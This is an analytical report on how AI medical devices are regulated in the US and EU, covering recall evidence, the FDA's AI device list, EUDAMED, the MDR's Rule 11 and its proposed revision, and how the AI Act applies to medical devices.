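Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in the raw figures. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. But most of the gap disappeared once they accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information was missing. The uncertainty around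 each estimate was several times larger than the differences between the estimates.

Hardware is a likely reason. In Ren's data, companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of the stand-alone programs. Many entries on the FDA's AI list are whole scanners or monitors that include some AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for problems such as a cracked probe handle, low battery life and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A clinical study of an algorithm would not have prevented those problems. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may partly reflect the difference between scanners and software.

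Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger concluded that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components of the devices they studied. That is mildly reassuring at best, because faulty AI may never lead to a recall. An operator notices when a scanner breaks, but if a program misses a small tumor, the radiologist may miss it too, and then nobody files a report. Lin and colleagues warn that the FDA's adverse event database may not capture such errors. It held 489 reports on 36 of the devices they studied, including 30 injuries and one death.

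### Evidence that the public cannot see

All these studies measured public evidence, and regulators see more than the public does. The FDA acknowledges that its public releases omit most of the information in applications, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The agency also says that the devices on its list have passed "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", as AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reported. In Europe, the current regulation requires clinical evidence for every AI product but does not make that evidence public, Antonissen and colleagues note. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence need not mean poor oversight.

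This reply is convincing for devices whose summaries lack the relevant information, such as the 180 with missing information in the 903-device study, but much less so for the 218 that Ren and colleagues recorded as having no clinical study. Lin and colleagues also point out that the FDA's summaries are supposed to present the evidence behind its decisions, so it would be odd to leave out a major trial.

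Even if regulators have ample evidence on file, a hospital choosing between two products can't read it. Public reporting does not seem to be improving much. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021–25 for evidence on six aspects of trustworthiness, such as fairness and robustness. They excluded 586 for lack of relevant evidence and found none in 128 of the rest, so 714 summaries (65%) had nothing on any of the six. Among the summaries they kept, later ones were no more likely to cover at least three aspects. The researchers could not tell whether companies had skipped the work or had done it but not published it.

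It is also unclear whether the evidence for AI devices is weaker than the evidence for other devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, and they note that researchers have found gaps in the evidence for traditional devices too.

Another reply is that many of these products don't need a trial of patient outcomes. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that if a program only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, proof of accuracy may be enough, and a large trial might do little except raise the price. Many brain-imaging products only take such measurements. Trials are also slow compared with software development, so the version under test may be obsolete before the results arrive.

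This argument is good for measuring tools, and because of them "3 of 1,357" is a poor summary of how many devices lack adequate evidence. The argument is weaker for a program that marks where a radiologist should look for cancer. Its benefit depends on whether the radiologist notices the alert, accepts it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A developer cannot learn any of this by running the software alone on archived scans. Studies of radiologists using such software are feasible. Antonissen and colleagues cite two large ones in breast cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, though they found that research of this quality was still rare outside breast imaging.

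## What have regulators done about the gaps the study described?

Muehlematter and colleagues called for more public information about AI devices in the United States and for a public database of devices in Europe. The FDA has since published a list of AI devices, and the EU has made part of its database mandatory. Only the FDA's list has a documented link to the study.

### The study's part in the FDA's list

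The FDA published its first list of AI devices on 22 September 2021, eight months after the study came out. The list had 343 entries, according to Citeline's *New FDA Web Page Spotlights AI/ML Progress*, and gave each device's name, maker, submission number and authorization date. The FDA said in its announcement that it wanted to increase transparency about these devices.

The FDA assembled the list by searching its own public records, manufacturers' materials and five outside resources. The five were the supplementary appendix to the Zurich study and databases from the American College of Radiology, the news outlet STAT, The Medical Futurist and a Nature website. The agency said it had not verified the contents of the outside resources.

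The study's appendix is a plausible source for the entry on SnoreSounds, which was already on this first list. But the FDA also had the company's confidential application, and the list doesn't give the source of each entry, so nobody outside the agency can tell how many of the 343 entries came from the appendix. The FDA didn't copy the whole appendix, since at least 10 of the study's devices are missing even from the later version of the list.

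Other American measures originated before the study, so it can't have prompted them. The FDA published its action plan for AI software on 12 January 2021, six days before the study appeared. The FDA proposed the "predetermined change control plan" in 2019 and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In such a plan, a company describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

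### How complete is the American list now?

The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by 4 September 2026, almost five times its original size. The latest decision on it dated from 29 June, IntuitionLabs reports, so new devices can take at least two months to appear. Mesko (2026) notes in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that radiology still has the most devices and that most devices still come through the 510(k) route. Radiology software made up about 81% of the FDA's July 2025 update, according to AuntMinnie, compared with 58% of the American devices in the Zurich study.

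A researcher who wants to count American AI devices can now start from the FDA's list instead of searching 15,908 510(k) entries. But the FDA still relies mainly on AI terms in public summaries and on device classifications, so it can miss the same kinds of product as the Zurich researchers' keyword search, and might leave out a new device like SnoreSounds.

The agency could fix this by requiring every applicant to declare whether its device uses machine learning, and publishing the answers. So far it only encourages companies to include this information in their summaries. It also plans to "explore methods" for tagging devices built on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include language models. Hospitals could use the tags to see which products contain a language model, but the tags too would depend partly on what companies choose to disclose.

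Some newer device types are easier to find. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the agency's device news, lists formal classifications in June and September 2026 for two types with "machine learning" in their names. One covers software that takes measurements from medical images, and the other heart-related notification software. The Zurich researchers' first keyword search would have found both. However, older types keep their names, and developers still use those types.

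The other problem in the United States is that the public documents contain little information about each device. The list has barely changed this, because it links to the same incomplete summaries as before.

### A European database, four years late

The European Commission planned to have its device database, EUDAMED, working by 2022. It missed that date, and in July 2024 the EU published a law that let the Commission introduce the database one module at a time. Four of the six modules became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to TÜV NORD's *EUDAMED mandatory use of first four modules from May 28 2026*.

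Three of the first four mandatory EUDAMED modules hold information about companies, individual devices, and notified bodies and their certificates. The fourth supports market surveillance and is for authorities only, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from the Austrian regulator BASG. Manufacturers had until 28 November 2026 to finish registering older devices, according to DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use*. The two modules still to come cover clinical studies and incident reports, and would be the most useful for judging how well a device works.

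Even notified bodies want more information. In August 2026, a trade group asked the authorities to give these bodies access to EUDAMED so that they could focus their checks on the riskiest products, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

EUDAMED should make it much easier to check whether a particular product has a CE mark and when it got its certificate. It is much less useful for finding all the AI devices, because none of the four modules is a register of AI products. Anyone repeating the study would probably still have to search by keyword or start from a list of known products.

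Researchers have been using private lists instead. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, found their 16 European products through the Health AI Register, a website that tracks such software. These lists are also incomplete. MyBusinessFuture, a business website, cites an estimate of at least 219 AI devices with a CE mark in January 2025. The Zurich researchers had found 240 almost five years earlier, so the estimate is almost certainly too low unless many products have disappeared.

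### Rule 11

Europe has changed its rules for AI software far more than it has changed its public records. Under the old directive, more than a third of the European devices in the Zurich study were in class I, which generally required no outside review.

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced the directive in May 2021 and introduced Rule 11, a classification rule for software. According to the Johner Institute's copy of the rule, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

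Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical software in class I, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*. For example, a program that looks for fractures provides information for a diagnosis, so it needs a notified body even if a mistake would do little harm.

The lung products that Antonissen and colleagues studied fit this description. Ten of the 16 had certificates under the MDR, seven in class IIb and three in class IIa. The other six had certificates under the old directive, two of them in class I. The sample is small and covers only software for analyzing lung nodules, where a missed cancer could be fatal, so it can't show how AI devices in general are distributed across risk classes. But the change has been slow for these products. In January 2025, more than three and a half years after the MDR took effect, over a third of them were still being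 sold under the old rules.

### Does Europe still come first?

Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, repeats the Zurich study's figures but objects that "this comparison is history". He argues that the old directive was more permissive than the FDA, whereas the MDR is supposed to be much stricter. The MDR also tightened the accreditation and supervision of notified bodies, whose uneven standards the Zurich researchers suspected had affected their results. Meanwhile, the FDA had become more open to new technology.

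Wellnhofer is right that companies can't use the study to decide where to apply today. Its data end in March 2020, 14 months before the MDR began to apply, so Europe's 137-day lead was measured entirely under the old system. His objection doesn't affect the study's counts, which cover only 2015–20.

This also doesn't show that approval now comes first in the United States, because Wellnhofer had no newer dates to compare and wrote that a systematic comparison was impossible at the time. One reason to expect a smaller European lead is that many products that once needed no outside review now have to wait for a notified body. But companies may still choose to file in Europe first.

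One of Wellnhofer's own examples shows that the stricter rules didn't keep ambitious products out of Europe. Oxipit's ChestLink received a class IIb certificate under the MDR to report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. The company had first tested it under supervision for more than a year, on over 500,000 images.

To settle the matter, someone would have to collect authorization dates, and ideally filing dates, for devices that reached both markets after May 2021.

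### The proposal to loosen Rule 11

The European Commission proposed changing Rule 11 on 16 December 2025, in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), before anyone had measured the rule's effect on that lead. A Commission official told a meeting covered by RAPS that the aim was to match the class of software more closely to its clinical risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026), an EU evaluation had found cases of "unnecessary up-classification", especially where a program contributes only indirectly to a doctor's decision.

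Under the new version, medical software would generally start in class I instead of a higher one, and move up only if it met one of several listed conditions. The change could save small companies a lot of time and money, but it would remove the outside check on software that stayed in class I.

Lawyers disagree about how much software the change would move to a lower class. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* predicts that it could put significantly more software in class I. Osborne Clarke expects lower classes for less critical programs, but no change for those whose errors could directly cause death or irreversible harm. Gleiss Lutz warns that the wording could "exacerbate, instead of solving, the problem".

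The warning is based on a condition that mentions "non-serious situations". For example, the general rule would put an app that helps a doctor choose a cream for mild eczema in class I. But mild eczema is a non-serious situation, so a strict reader could conclude that the app belongs in class IIa. If non-serious situations lead to class IIa and serious ones to something higher, hardly anything is left for class I.

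COCIR, the imaging industry's trade association, similarly objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. The first two terms matter because an international risk scale for medical software, which Wellnhofer reproduces, gives a higher rating to software that drives a patient's care than to software that informs it. A program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan could plausibly be described either way. COCIR has proposed its own wording.

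Specialists disagree so much that any forecast of how many AI devices would return to self-assessment is a guess. The number will depend on the final text and on how authorities interpret it.

Other parts of the proposal would ease the requirements on manufacturers. According to Gleiss Lutz, they could in some cases show that a device is safe and works as intended without clinical evidence. They would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain less severe incidents. Authorities would no longer fully reassess each notified body every five years.

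The EU reform is not law yet. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on it in December. The Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a final text.

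### Medical devices under the AI Act

The December 2025 proposal would also have taken medical devices largely out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's heaviest duties, including requirements on training data, documentation and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. The Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from most of these duties and take account of the duties in later medical device rules instead.

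The Parliament and the Council rejected this on 7 May 2026, and AI medical devices stayed fully within the high-risk rules. As a compromise, the Commission can limit how the Act applies where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. The amendments were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also postponed the duties for medical devices until August 2028.

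The trade association MedTech Europe had wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through the medical device regulations alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complained that industrial AI won an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany but medical technology did not.

The worry about duplication has some support. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 academic articles and found that problems with the regulatory framework came up most often. The MDR and the AI Act take different approaches to risk management and to monitoring products after sale. Europe also has no harmonized technical standards for AI medical devices, so some companies use FDA guidance to help with the European process. The review counts how often authors raised a problem but doesn't measure what the overlap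 costs.

When the duties begin, high-risk AI devices will face requirements that other devices of the same class do not. Manufacturers and notified bodies will have to establish whether a product contains AI. If someone publishes that information, a proper count of AI devices in Europe could eventually be possible.

The reform of Rule 11 could undo part of this. Software that moved down to class I would no longer need outside review by a notified body, so it would generally also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, as Covington's *European Commission announces long-awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025) points out. It could then avoid that law's strictest duties.

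### Generative AI and exemptions in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for medical devices, and the FDA still reviews AI products through the routes that the study described. Those routes are less well suited to generative AI, which produces text or images. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same generative AI device may perform differently in different settings or make up information. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. In March, it gave a product for patients from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which is not an authorization.

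On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices. It asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, and took comments until 19 October. The paper creates no new requirements. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has since made AI one of its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

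Whatever the FDA decides, developers of the first generative AI devices may have trouble using the 510(k) route, because there is apparently no authorized generative product to name as a predicate. They may have to use De Novo instead.

Congress has required the FDA to report on any changes in the law it needs to oversee AI devices after they reach hospitals. Some people want a separate framework that would treat generative systems more like doctors than like devices, while others think the FDA's existing powers are sufficient.

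The FDA has also considered exempting some radiology software from the 510(k) requirement, and it published a notice on this on 16 September 2026, according to its news log. The notice covers programs that help detect or diagnose disease and programs that flag urgent scans, as BriefCase does. Exempt products would skip the 510(k) review, and they would also have no clearance entry or public summary, which both the Zurich researchers and the FDA used to build their lists.
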